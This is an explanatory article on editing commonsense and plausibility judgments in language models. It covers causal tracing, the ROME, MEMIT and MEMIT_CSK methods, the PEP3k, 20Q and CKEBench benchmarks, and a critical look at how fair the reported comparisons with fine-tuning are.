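# Editing commonsense and plausibility knowledge in language models

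## Commonsense judgments and how a model's weights are edited

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Model editing changes a trained model's answers to chosen inputs and should leave its other answers unchanged. Researchers developed the main methods for editing facts about named people, places and companies. Since 2023, some have tried the same methods on everyday judgments, such as whether soil can absorb oil.

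Questions of commonsense knowledge, meaning what most people take for granted about everyday objects, events and people, can have several right answers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the location of the Eiffel Tower, which can only be Paris, with the color of an apple, which can be green, red, yellow or something in between, but not transparent. To correct the tower's location, an editor can raise the probability of "Paris" and lower that of every other word. Raising the probability of "green" at the expense of "red" would replace one good answer with another.

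Commonsense knowledge is also harder to test. "People eat" can continue with rice, meat or bread, so the model's single most likely completion reveals little about its knowledge of what people eat. Gupta and colleagues instead gave the model a whole statement, made of a subject, a verb and an object, and had it output True or False. Each statement then has one right answer, so editing methods built for facts can work with it.

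### Plausibility and typicality

The True or False verdict concerns plausibility, meaning whether an event could reasonably happen, even if it is rare. Typicality is how usual the event is. *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (Wang, Durrett and Erk, 2018) illustrates the difference with examples of a man swallowing something. Swallowing a piece of candy is both typical and plausible. Swallowing a paintball is atypical but still plausible, because a paintball is small enough to swallow. Swallowing a desk is neither typical nor plausible, because a desk is too big, but people seldom write that down.

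Wang and colleagues built a dataset on this idea. Crowd workers combined 150 concrete verbs with 450 concrete nouns and were told to include odd combinations as well as ordinary ones. Five workers then judged each triple, which left 3,062 triples, half of them plausible. A small neural classifier that used only word vectors, which reflect how words occur together in text, got 68% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding human annotations of size, weight, rigidity and a few other properties raised its accuracy to 76%. The dataset, now known as PEP3k, is one of the two that Gupta and colleagues used in their editing experiments. Their version of the data comes from *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021), which also emphasizes atypical yet plausible events as what distinguishes plausibility tests from older tests of which nouns a verb prefers.

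The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to whether the event it describes is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models (trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants) on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence describes a possible event and the other an impossible one. When the possible event was also typical, the models mostly ranked its sentence higher. In the hard pairs, the possible sentence described an unlikely event with an unrelated word ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer"), while the impossible one used a related word ("by the brake"). Every model scored at or below chance on these pairs, and smaller models often beat larger ones. The impossible sentences all put an inanimate thing in a role that needs a living one, so the result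 covers only one kind of impossibility, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

A model's internal states may contain information that its sentence probabilities don't show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looked for directions in those states that separate classes of events. Positions along the direction from probable to improbable correlated very well with people's ratings of likelihood. Positions along the direction from improbable to impossible also correlated with likelihood, but they correlated with how easily people can picture the scene and whether the sentence is grammatical as well. A small change to the weights might be enough if a model already computes something close to the right distinction but doesn't use it. If the model never computes the distinction, an edit has to supply it statement by statement.

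### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens and keeps a vector, the hidden state, at each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention layer moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the feed-forward part of the block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix, W. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

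Attention in these models lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. This hardly matters for facts, since the prompt usually names the subject and the answer comes after it, but it matters a good deal for plausibility. The state at "soil" is the same in "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire". The state at "absorbs" can reflect the subject and the verb, and only the state at the object, "oil" or "fire", can reflect the whole event. Changing what the network does at the subject therefore changes it for every sentence that opens with that subject, and later computation has to distinguish oil from fire. This is one reason Gupta and colleagues let MEMIT_CSK, their version of the main editing method, work at the verb or the object as well.

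### Causal tracing

An editor first has to choose which weights to change. The usual tool is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced for facts. It runs the same model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle".
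2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, enough to obscure the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the state saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

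The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. The indirect effect of a state is the probability with that state restored, minus the corrupted one. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 when the experimenter restores one state. The total effect is then 0.70 and that state's indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring it alone recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. Experimenters repeat this for every position and layer and average over many prompts to map which states do the most to recover the answer.

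On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. They also found strong effects at the last position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed directly from that state. When they restored MLP and attention contributions separately at the subject, the MLP contributions recovered at most 6.6 points and the attention contributions at most 1.6.

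In a further check, the experimenter restores a state as before but holds the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring a lower-layer state then no longer has its effect, so its contribution must pass through the MLPs above it. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead does not reduce the effect by a comparable amount.

In the plausibility version, Gupta and colleagues added noise to the subject, the verb or the object in turn and measured the probability of the correct label, True or False. In either version, a high indirect effect shows only that one state carries enough information to bring the answer back. That state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the map marks where the information is present, which may not be where the weights store it or the best place to write a correction. In their survey *Knowledge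 Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) present two rival hypotheses, one that knowledge sits in particular modules and the other that it lies in the connections between components.

### Writing an edit into the weights

Building on the MLP results, Meng and colleagues treated the matrix W as a store of pairs, in which a key vector k retrieves a value vector Wk. In this view, the key represents the subject and the value represents what the model recalls about it. Their first method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), edits one fact in one layer. It takes the key from the subject's last token, averaged over several random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value vector that makes the model predict the new answer when inserted at that point, with a penalty for changing how the model categorizes the subject. Finally, it changes W so that the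 key produces exactly that value, while affecting other keys as little as possible.

ROME makes edits one at a time, and the damage accumulates. In a later test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, performance began to fall at 32 edits. That test appears in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which used a method called MEMIT to make thousands of edits at once. Like ROME, MEMIT begins by using gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce an error) to find a target for each edit. The target is a hidden state, at the last layer to be changed, that would make the model give the wanted answer. The weight changes have to produce the difference between this target and the current state.

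For a single layer, MEMIT then asks for a new matrix with a small total squared error over two groups of pairs: the new ones, and the old ones that the layer already stores. Let K₀ hold the old keys as columns and M₀ their values, and let K and M hold the new keys and the values wanted for them. If training left the old matrix W₀ as the best fit to the old pairs, then

W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

The best fit to old and new pairs together, W₀ + Δ, satisfies

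(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + MKᵀ

Subtracting one from the other removes the old values, which nobody has a record of. With R = M − W₀K for the gap between the wanted and the present outputs, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, what remains is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The old keys are also unknown, but the formula needs only their summary, C₀. Meng and colleagues estimated it by running 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, averaging kkᵀ over the resulting keys, and multiplying by a constant λ, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. Choosing a large λ means assuming that the layer holds many old pairs and weighting them heavily relative to the new ones.

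A case with two-dimensional keys and a single output number shows what the formula does. Let the key to edit be k = (1, 0), let the wanted change in its output be 2, and let C₀ be the identity matrix. Then C₀ + kkᵀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its inverse has ½ and 1, and

Δ = 2 × (1, 0) × (C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = (1, 0)

The edited key's output changes by 1, half the requested amount, because the update is also fitted to the old pairs, whose outputs should stay the same. The output for a similar key, (0.8, 0.6), changes by 0.8, though no change to it was requested. The output for a key at right angles, (0, 1), does not change. If C₀ is reduced to 0.1 times the identity, the old pairs get a tenth of the weight and Δ becomes (2/1.1, 0). The outputs for the three keys then change by about 1.82, 1.45 and 0, respectively.

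| Key | C₀ = identity | C₀ = 0.1 × identity |
|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Similar key (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Orthogonal key (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The edit now nearly reaches its target, but it also moves the similar key. With C₀ equal to the identity, ROME's exact constraint would move the edited key by the full 2 and the similar key by 1.6. Meng and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a full-size model, GPT-J, when they varied λ. Higher values protected unrelated answers and fluency, but the edits were weaker and generalized less well to rephrasings.

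Setting C₀ to a multiple of the identity simply penalizes the size of the change. *CaseEdit* (2025), a later paper on editing commonsense in small models, presents MEMIT this way. The real C₀ is not a multiple of the identity, because keys use some directions more than others and the directions are correlated. If C₀ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, Δ is about (1.14, −0.57). The output for the orthogonal key then changes by −0.57, so orthogonality alone does not protect a key's output from the edit.

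For commonsense, the row for similar keys matters most. The test statements that Gupta and colleagues attached to the plausible statement "Soil absorbs oil" include "Dirt absorbs oil", which a correction should also change, and "Rocks absorbs oil", which it should leave alone. The formula changes each statement only according to how the key for "dirt" or "rocks" lies relative to the key for "soil", which may not match whether dirt or rocks absorb oil. "Soil absorbs fire", which the edit should also leave alone, is even harder to protect if the edit is at the subject, because it then has exactly the same key as the edited statement.

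MEMIT spreads the change across several layers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, where severing the MLPs had made the largest difference in causal tracing. The algorithm changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target at layer 8. It then reruns the model, because the change to layer 3 affects every layer above it, and changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. This continues up to layer 8, which closes the rest. Smaller changes in several places tend to do less damage than a large one in a single place. In their tests, using more layers improved the edits, and edits to late MLP layers or to attention worked considerably worse. These results broadly support the choice of region, but they compare it with plainly bad ones and do not show that tracing can identify the best layer for a given edit.

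### Efficacy, relapse and specificity

Gupta and colleagues define efficacy as the share of the model's previous errors that an edit corrects, and relapse as the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. An edit has to be judged on both. If a model judges 760 of 1,000 statements correctly, an edit with 90% efficacy repairs 216 of the 240 errors. If the edit also has a relapse of 40%, it breaks 304 correct answers, leaving the model with 672 correct, fewer than before. The usual baseline for editing, repair fine-tuning (ordinary further training on the known errors), can fail in this way because it has nothing that represents the old answers as C₀ does.

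Specificity is how well an edit preserves the answers it isn't meant to change. Gupta and colleagues test it on statements similar to the edited one, such as "Rocks absorbs oil", and report the share of predictions that stay the same after the edit, whether or not they were correct before. An unedited model therefore scores 100%.

The MEMIT paper defines efficacy and specificity differently, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared directly. In its main test, which uses invented facts, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the invented one, and unedited GPT-J scores 83.5%.

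### Scoring an answer and writing one

Most of these measures compare the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate answers supplied by the experimenter. The plausibility task has only two candidates, and the more probable one counts as the model's answer, even if both probabilities are small. A model that assigns 0.02 to "True" and 0.01 to "False" is scored as answering "True", although it would most likely have written some other word if it could generate any word.

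Scoring a given answer reveals less about what a model would generate when the answer is longer than one token. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the correct earlier tokens in place, a method known as teacher forcing. In open generation, the model has no answer options and no correct prefix, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next.

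Suppose an editor wants a model to say that a person about to marry probably wants "to plan the wedding carefully", and count each word as a token. After the edit, the model's top choice is wrong for the first word but right for the other four if it is given the correct preceding words. Teacher forcing supplies those words, so it gives a token accuracy of 80%. In open generation, the model begins with a different word and may never produce anything like the phrase.

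In the MEMIT experiments of 2022, the two kinds of test gave sharply different results. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 invented facts into GPT-J, then compared probabilities and had the edited models write freely about the subjects. Their fluency score measures the variety of short word sequences and falls when a text is repetitive. Their consistency score measures how closely the wording matches a reference text from Wikipedia.

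| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Efficacy (%) | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, but Meng and colleagues judged that the edited model failed completely at generating text. Text from the model edited with ROME stayed fairly varied but lost nearly all connection with the subject matter. Only MEMIT passed both kinds of test, but the facts tested had answers of only a word or a short name.

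Commonsense knowledge makes the writing test harder both to pass and to grade. Someone about to marry may want to plan the wedding, buy a ring or calm down, so a model that writes one of these isn't wrong just because the editor had another in mind. Requiring a match with the target phrase is therefore too strict, but checking only that the model gives the phrase a high probability under teacher forcing is too lenient. Free-text editing, which targets a whole phrase or sentence, faces both problems.

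## The view that plausibility judgments can be repaired in early layers

Gupta and colleagues studied GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, both models from 2019. They asked whether information about plausibility sits in particular hidden states, as information about facts seems to, and whether changing the weights there corrects the model's wrong judgments. They answered yes to both. They reported that early MLP layers have a strong causal effect on whether the model labels a statement True or False, and that editing a few of those layers can correct hundreds of wrong labels. They hoped that people could one day correct a model's common sense on the fly, without retraining it.

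### The two sets of statements

The first dataset is PEP3k, the 3,062 physical events that Wang and colleagues collected. Its labels are fairly reliable, since all five crowd workers agreed on 90% of them.

The second, 20Q, comes from games of Twenty Questions, in which one player asks about a hidden topic and the other answers "always", "usually", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* describes how the games were converted into triples. For example, "Does it lay eggs?", asked about a cat, becomes an event with "cat" as its subject. An event is labeled implausible only if all three annotators chose "never". "Rarely" counts as plausible, so a wolf wearing a collar is labeled plausible. The dataset has 5,096 triples, half of them plausible. Some labels are debatable. "Furnishings make noise" is labeled False, although chairs creak,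 so an edit that changes a model's answer from True to False teaches it something doubtful.

Gupta and colleagues had GPT-3 turn the triples into grammatical sentences and divided each dataset into three parts.

| Split | Use | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Teaching the model the task | 1,225 | 2,006 |
| Edit validation set | Causal tracing and choice of settings | 306 | 507 |
| Edit set | Final comparison | 1,531 | 2,548 |

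The 20Q splits add up to 5,061, which is 35 short of the full dataset. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it is too small to matter.

### Tracing before and after base fine-tuning

The unmodified GPT-2 XL performed close to chance (about 50%), correctly labeling 51.30% of the PEP3k validation set and 51.87% of the 20Q validation set. Adjusting for the model's general preference for one label over the other raised the PEP3k figure only to 52.94%. Causal tracing on this model produced maps with no recognizable pattern.

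Gupta and colleagues had expected something like this. Tracing measures how much of a lost probability is recovered when a state is restored, so the corruption has to lower the probability first. If the right label has a probability of 0.52 in the clean run and 0.50 in the corrupted one, restoring a state can recover only 0.02, and differences between layers are too small to distinguish from noise.

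They therefore first trained the models on the labeled training set, a step they call base fine-tuning. Accuracy for GPT-2 XL rose to 77.12% on PEP3k and 73.96% on 20Q. They then traced these base models on the validation statements that the models labeled correctly. The maps now showed a pattern, with late-layer effects at the last position, which tracing also finds for facts, and strong early-layer effects at the corrupted word. The early-layer effects were stronger at that word's last token than at its first.

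When the experimenters severed the MLP contributions, the early effect clearly shrank. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the early effect on PEP3k peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object. Meng and colleagues had found the peak for facts at layer 15 of the same model, which may or may not reflect a difference in where the knowledge is stored.

GPT-2 may have known something about which events are possible even though it scored near chance before fine-tuning. *Is This Just Fantasy?* found that hidden states in other models can track human judgments of likelihood. Results on the same two datasets also support this possibility. RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, scored 0.56 on PEP3k and 0.57 on 20Q when *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* used its raw probabilities. The score is the chance that the model ranks a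 random plausible event above a random implausible one, so guessing would score 0.5. After training to tell events found in Wikipedia from scrambled versions of them, without human plausibility labels, RoBERTa scored 0.64 and 0.67. Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019), in *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, had earlier found that pretrained models judge physical plausibility well after training on labeled examples.

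So GPT-2 XL probably already had some of the knowledge it needed in its weights, but a bare prompt didn't elicit it. Fine-tuning on 1,225 labeled statements can also teach a model new things, and it certainly teaches the model to connect an event with the words True and False. Tracing can't distinguish what the model already knew from what it learned in fine-tuning. The early-layer pattern was found in a model that had just been fine-tuned on this one task, so fine-tuning may have created some of it.

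This limits the method's practical use. The factual experiments with MEMIT started from an off-the-shelf model, whereas Gupta and colleagues repaired the mistakes of a specialized classifier. Correcting GPT-2's plausibility judgments this way would first require a labeled dataset and a round of ordinary training, which is part of the work that editing is supposed to avoid. A newer model that can already answer such questions might not need the extra step, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one.

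### Choosing a word and a window of layers

MEMIT edits at the last token of the subject, which suits facts better than whole events. The first change in MEMIT_CSK is therefore to try editing at the last token of the subject, verb and object separately, and to keep whichever position does best on the validation set.

The second change is to how the layers are chosen. Gupta and colleagues describe the original procedure as finding the layer with the highest average indirect effect, then editing it together with the four layers before it. The choice doesn't depend on the effects of those four, so most of the edited layers can have little effect.

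They illustrate this with an imaginary model of ten layers. The average indirect effect at the chosen token is zero at layer 1 and climbs by 0.1 per layer to 0.3 at layer 4. It peaks at 0.5 in layer 5, stays at 0.4 for layers 6 and 7, and drops to 0.3, 0.2 and zero in the last three. MEMIT therefore edits layers 1 to 5, whose average is (0.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.22. A moving average does the same sum for every window of five:

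| Layers | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (MEMIT's choice) | 0.22 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.30 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.36 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.38 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.26 |

Layers 4 to 8 have the highest average because this window includes the strong layers on both sides of the peak. MEMIT_CSK adds the window to the list of candidates.

The moving average was used only to find candidate windows. The search also included MEMIT's own window, windows of both three and five layers, and neighboring windows shifted by one layer. For object edits, it also included the first layers of the network, because the tracing showed a small bump there. The search then selected among these windows by their scores on the validation set.

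Judging by the best-performing settings, the moving average seems to matter less than the worked example suggests. PEP3k has six such settings, one for each combination of model (GPT-2 Large or XL) and edited word (subject, verb or object). Only the verb edit in GPT-2 Large used the window with the highest moving average. Both subject edits used MEMIT's original window. The verb edit in GPT-2 XL, which gave the paper's best result, used layers 6 to 8 and left out layer 5, where the verb's effect was greatest. The object's effect in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 12, but the best edit used layers 3 to 5.

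This agrees with a finding about facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the paper compared the strength of the tracing effect at each layer with how well a ROME edit worked there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised that to 94.8%. Some layers are good places to edit regardless of what tracing shows for a given fact. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as one reason for their broad search. Gupta and colleagues' results support the claim that early layers are good places to repair plausibility judgments, but give much less support to the idea that tracing identifies the right layers.

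On PEP3k, most of the improvement over plain MEMIT came with editing at the verb instead of the subject. GPT-2 XL's F1 score on the validation set was 90.51 with plain MEMIT and 95.09 with the verb edit. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is close to accuracy here because the labels are balanced.) On 20Q, the subject was still the best place to edit, and a different set of layers raised the score from 90.32 to 92.31.

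Editing at the verb scores highest on PEP3k, which is odd because the state at the verb can't yet reflect the object. An edit there can still score well if few other test statements begin with the same subject and verb, or if later layers distinguish the objects. The F1 score does not show which of these happened.

### Repairs on the edit sets

The final comparison tests what Gupta and colleagues call configuration generalization. Searching for good settings takes time and computing power, and someone who corrects a model on the fly can't repeat the search for each batch of corrections. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose the word, the layers and the learning rate on the validation set and used the same settings on the edit set.

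One version of the rival method, repair fine-tuning, followed the same procedure and used the number of passes through the data (epochs) found on the validation set. A second version trained for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest F1. The results for GPT-2 XL are below, in percent.

| Method | PEP3k F1 | Efficacy | Relapse | 20Q F1 | Efficacy | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
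| Base model | 76.47 | 0 | 0 | 75.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair fine-tuning, fixed epochs | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |
| Repair fine-tuning, early stopping | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.8 |
| Edit at subject | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 86.46 | 65.73 | 6.90 |
| Edit at verb | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 79.03 | 35.91 | 7.11 |
| Edit at object | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |

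The PEP3k percentages mean that the base model labels about 1,171 of the 1,531 statements correctly and gets 360 wrong. The verb edit corrects 318 of these errors and introduces 82 new ones. Repair fine-tuning with early stopping corrects 183 and introduces 115. With fixed epochs, it corrects 356 of the 360 errors but introduces about 647, leaving the model far less accurate than before.

The subject edit on PEP3k uses the same word and layers as the original MEMIT, so that row also shows how the unmodified method performs on the edit set. The verb edit scores 7.18 points higher there, compared with 4.58 points higher on the validation set, which was used to choose the word. The final test therefore gives stronger support for trying words other than the subject.

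However, no single word is the right one to edit in every case, and editing the wrong one can lose most of the benefit. On 20Q, editing at the verb corrects little more than a third of the errors. Gupta and colleagues describe their method as very sensitive to the choice of word, and they leave open whether one is generally best. For a new kind of statement, an editor would again need labeled validation data to choose the word.

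The fixed-epoch baseline may have collapsed because it made too many weight updates. On PEP3k it used a batch size of 8 for 10 epochs. These settings produce 90 updates on the validation set, which holds 70 errors, and 450 on the edit set, which holds 360. Settings that were right for the smaller set are far too aggressive for one about five times as large. That is a real weakness for anyone who wants settings that carry over, but the collapse shows little about how well fine-tuning could do with a sensible stopping rule.

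### Whether the comparison is fair

The main claim is that editing beats the best repair fine-tuning by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. The PEP3k figure is consistent with the paper's own rules, since the verb edit did best on the validation set and scored 91.90 on the edit set, compared with 80.93 for the baseline.

The second figure, an advantage of 10.73 points over the baseline, does not follow the rule of choosing the edit in advance. On the 20Q validation set, the subject edit scored 92.31 and the object edit 91.12, so the rule selects the subject edit. That edit scores 86.46 on the edit set, 9.10 points above the baseline. The 10.73 points come from the object edit, which scores 88.09. The paper's text attributes the best validation result, a gain of 17.58 points, to the object edit, but its results table lists that gain under the subject edit.

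A larger bias favors the early-stopping baseline. Its checkpoint was chosen by F1 on the edit set, the same data used to grade it. The editing methods had no such help, apart from the late switch to the object on 20Q, which added 1.63 points. When the baseline is instead trained for a fixed number of epochs, it scores 24 points lower on PEP3k and 29 points lower on 20Q. Using the edit set accounts for only part of that gap, since a careful engineer could have used other labeled data to decide when to stop. Together, the two irregularities probably make editing look worse than it is, at least against this baseline.

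With GPT-2 Large, editing beat repair fine-tuning by 8.16 points on the edit sets of both PEP3k and 20Q. Repair fine-tuning did better on the validation sets, which were used to tune both methods' settings, scoring 95.75 to editing's 93.78 on PEP3k and 91.32 to 87.09 on 20Q. Editing's advantage for this model is therefore that its settings transfer better to the edit sets. With GPT-2 XL, editing won on both the edit and validation sets.

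Later research also suggests that the fine-tuning baseline should have been stronger. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) confirms that training only on the requested edits works badly, but shows that two small modifications let ordinary fine-tuning match or outperform specialized editors when there are many edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame fine-tuning's poor reputation on a habit of training on each example until it is learned before moving to the next. Gupta and colleagues avoided that mistake by training in batches over several epochs. But Yang and colleagues also found that editing researchers often tune the wrong part of the network, and got their own best results by restricting training to well-chosen weights. The comparison on PEP3k and 20Q includes no baseline of that kind. Since the editing method changes only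 a few early layers, fine-tuning those same layers would show how much of the gap between editing and fine-tuning comes from the location and how much from MEMIT's formula.

A more basic problem is that a method could get perfect scores without containing any common sense. The edit set is held out only in the sense that it isn't used to choose the settings. Its labels still determine the edits, because the experimenters compare the model's answers with the correct ones and tell the method to fix the errors. With only two labels, fixing an error means reversing the answer. A list of the 360 misjudged PEP3k statements, with an instruction to reverse the model's answer whenever one of them comes up, would have an efficacy of 100%, a relapse of zero and an F1 of 100.

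An F1 of 91.90 therefore shows that MEMIT_CSK can flip several hundred judgments by editing the same few layers, with modest damage to about 1,170 other judgments of the same kind. That is an achievement, since the fixed-epoch baseline broke more than half of those other judgments. But the score is not evidence that the edited model would judge 92% of new statements correctly. Gupta and colleagues built a separate set of probes to test whether a flip also changes the model's answer to a paraphrase or a neighboring statement, and the results were much less impressive.

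They offer further evidence for the link between tracing and repair. After editing GPT-2 XL at the verb, they traced the PEP3k statements that the edit had corrected and found an average indirect effect of up to 0.468 at the verb's last token. In the model repaired by fine-tuning, the highest effect there was 0.200, and the pattern looked much like the base model's. They take this as confirmation that localization improves where the edit is made. But MEMIT changes the weights so that the hidden state at the chosen token produces the wanted answer, so restoring that state afterwards should bring the answer back. A high effect at the verb confirms that the edit worked as designed, and a similar effect would be expected at any other token chosen for the edit.

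### Tests on larger models

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and was already an old model when Gupta and colleagues presented the work in December 2023. They name GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) as the natural next step but say they lacked the resources. Later papers on editing commonsense haven't extended the work to these models.

*CaseEdit* comes closest because it runs MEMIT_CSK, but again on GPT-2 XL, and on a quite different task. The edits give household objects an unusual use, property or place, such as using a butter knife to tighten screws, and the model then picks from five options. After 50 sequential edits, MEMIT_CSK scored 0.87 on the edited questions. Plain MEMIT scored 0.90, but on LLaMA 3.2 3B, a newer model twice the size, and *CaseEdit* attributes the lower scores of MEMIT_CSK to the older model. The comparison can't show which method is better,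 and it doesn't test whether the repairs on PEP3k and 20Q would hold up in a larger network.

Two other projects used larger models but did not include MEMIT_CSK. *ConKE* (2024) edits models of 6 to 8 billion parameters with MEMIT, ROME and a third general-purpose editor, GRACE. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) works with GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B and includes MEMIT among its baselines. Its edits target whole phrases instead of a True or False label, and its tracing led to a different conclusion about which layers to edit.

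## The view that commonsense is dispersed and needs wider edits

The repairs on PEP3k and 20Q only had to switch an answer between True and False. In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, presented in November 2024, Xiusheng Huang, Yequan Wang and colleagues used whole phrases as edit targets because they think users mostly want commonsense knowledge in that form. They argue that commonsense knowledge covers a broader range of situations than facts about named entities, takes more words to express, and concerns people and things in general. For example, a statement about what someone wants before a wedding could apply to anyone, whereas the president of a country is one particular person.

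These differences cause problems for earlier methods. Causal tracing measures the probability of a short answer, so it works poorly when the answer is a phrase. ROME writes every edit into the same layer, and MEMIT writes every edit into the same few layers, but Huang and colleagues conclude from their own tracing that commonsense is spread across many MLP and attention layers. So they built an editor that picks layers for each item and changes attention weights as well as MLP weights.

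### A benchmark of everyday consequences

The items come from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events and the inferences people draw from them. Each entry links two short texts by a relation. The relation xWant, for example, links an event to what the person involved wants next, and AtLocation links an object to its usual place. Huang and colleagues used 23 relations, which cover physical objects, social interactions and sequences of events. They removed entries with stray symbols and replaced each relation's code name with ordinary words, so that xWant became "as a result, PersonX wants". The benchmark, CKEBench, has 15,600 items. The largest group (3,224 items) describes what an event implies about a person's character or condition.

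Item 9313 has these parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Event | PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent |
| Connecting phrase | as a result, others want to |
| Target answer | to stop what they're doing |
| Reworded event | PersonX can inform PersonY that they are acting solipsistic and disrespectful |
| Neighboring event | PersonX breaks the enemy's ____ |

The item also includes versions that replace "PersonX" with another word. The example has flaws. Joining the connecting phrase to the target produces "want to to stop", the neighboring event still contains a blank that the filtering should have caught, and the target is only one of many reasonable answers.

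Huang and colleagues report that prompts average 72 tokens and targets 16, but their printed examples are much shorter. The prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" has 11 words and 59 characters, and its target is "live happily ever after". The averages would make more sense as character counts. If they are, a typical target is only a few tokens long, and CKEBench tests long answers less than its description suggests.

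### Tracing when the answer is a phrase

The localization method, Knowledge Localization for Free-Text (KLFT), keeps the three runs of causal tracing and adds the noise to the event, but it scores each layer by how close the model's written answer is in meaning to the target. Two other language models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B, each rate this closeness, and the layer's score is the average of the two ratings.

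A prompt about a named person might also bring up facts the model associates with the name. To remove this influence, Huang and colleagues replaced "PersonX" with several names and kept only the locations common to all versions. These locations were still in both MLP and attention layers.

They then traced 100 items for each relation, 2,300 in all, and recorded the three highest-scoring layers for each item. The top MLP layers were mostly in the front and middle of the network, which partly agrees with the early-layer tracing results for plausibility, while the top attention layers were scattered across most of the network.

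This scatter is hard to interpret, because every item has three highest-scoring layers, even if no layer matters much. Suppose a model has 30 layers and restoring any one attention state makes no real difference to what it writes. The ratings will still vary a little from run to run, so each layer will reach the top three for about a tenth of the items, and the map will seem to show some storage in every layer. A comparison with ratings from repeated corrupted runs, with nothing restored, would show how much of the scatter is noise, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

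Unlike an indirect effect, a KLFT score doesn't subtract the result of the corrupted run. If raters score the corrupted model's output at 0.3, a layer that contributes nothing also gets 0.3. This doesn't change the ranking of layers for an item, but it can make layers appear to contribute more than they do on a map of the scores.

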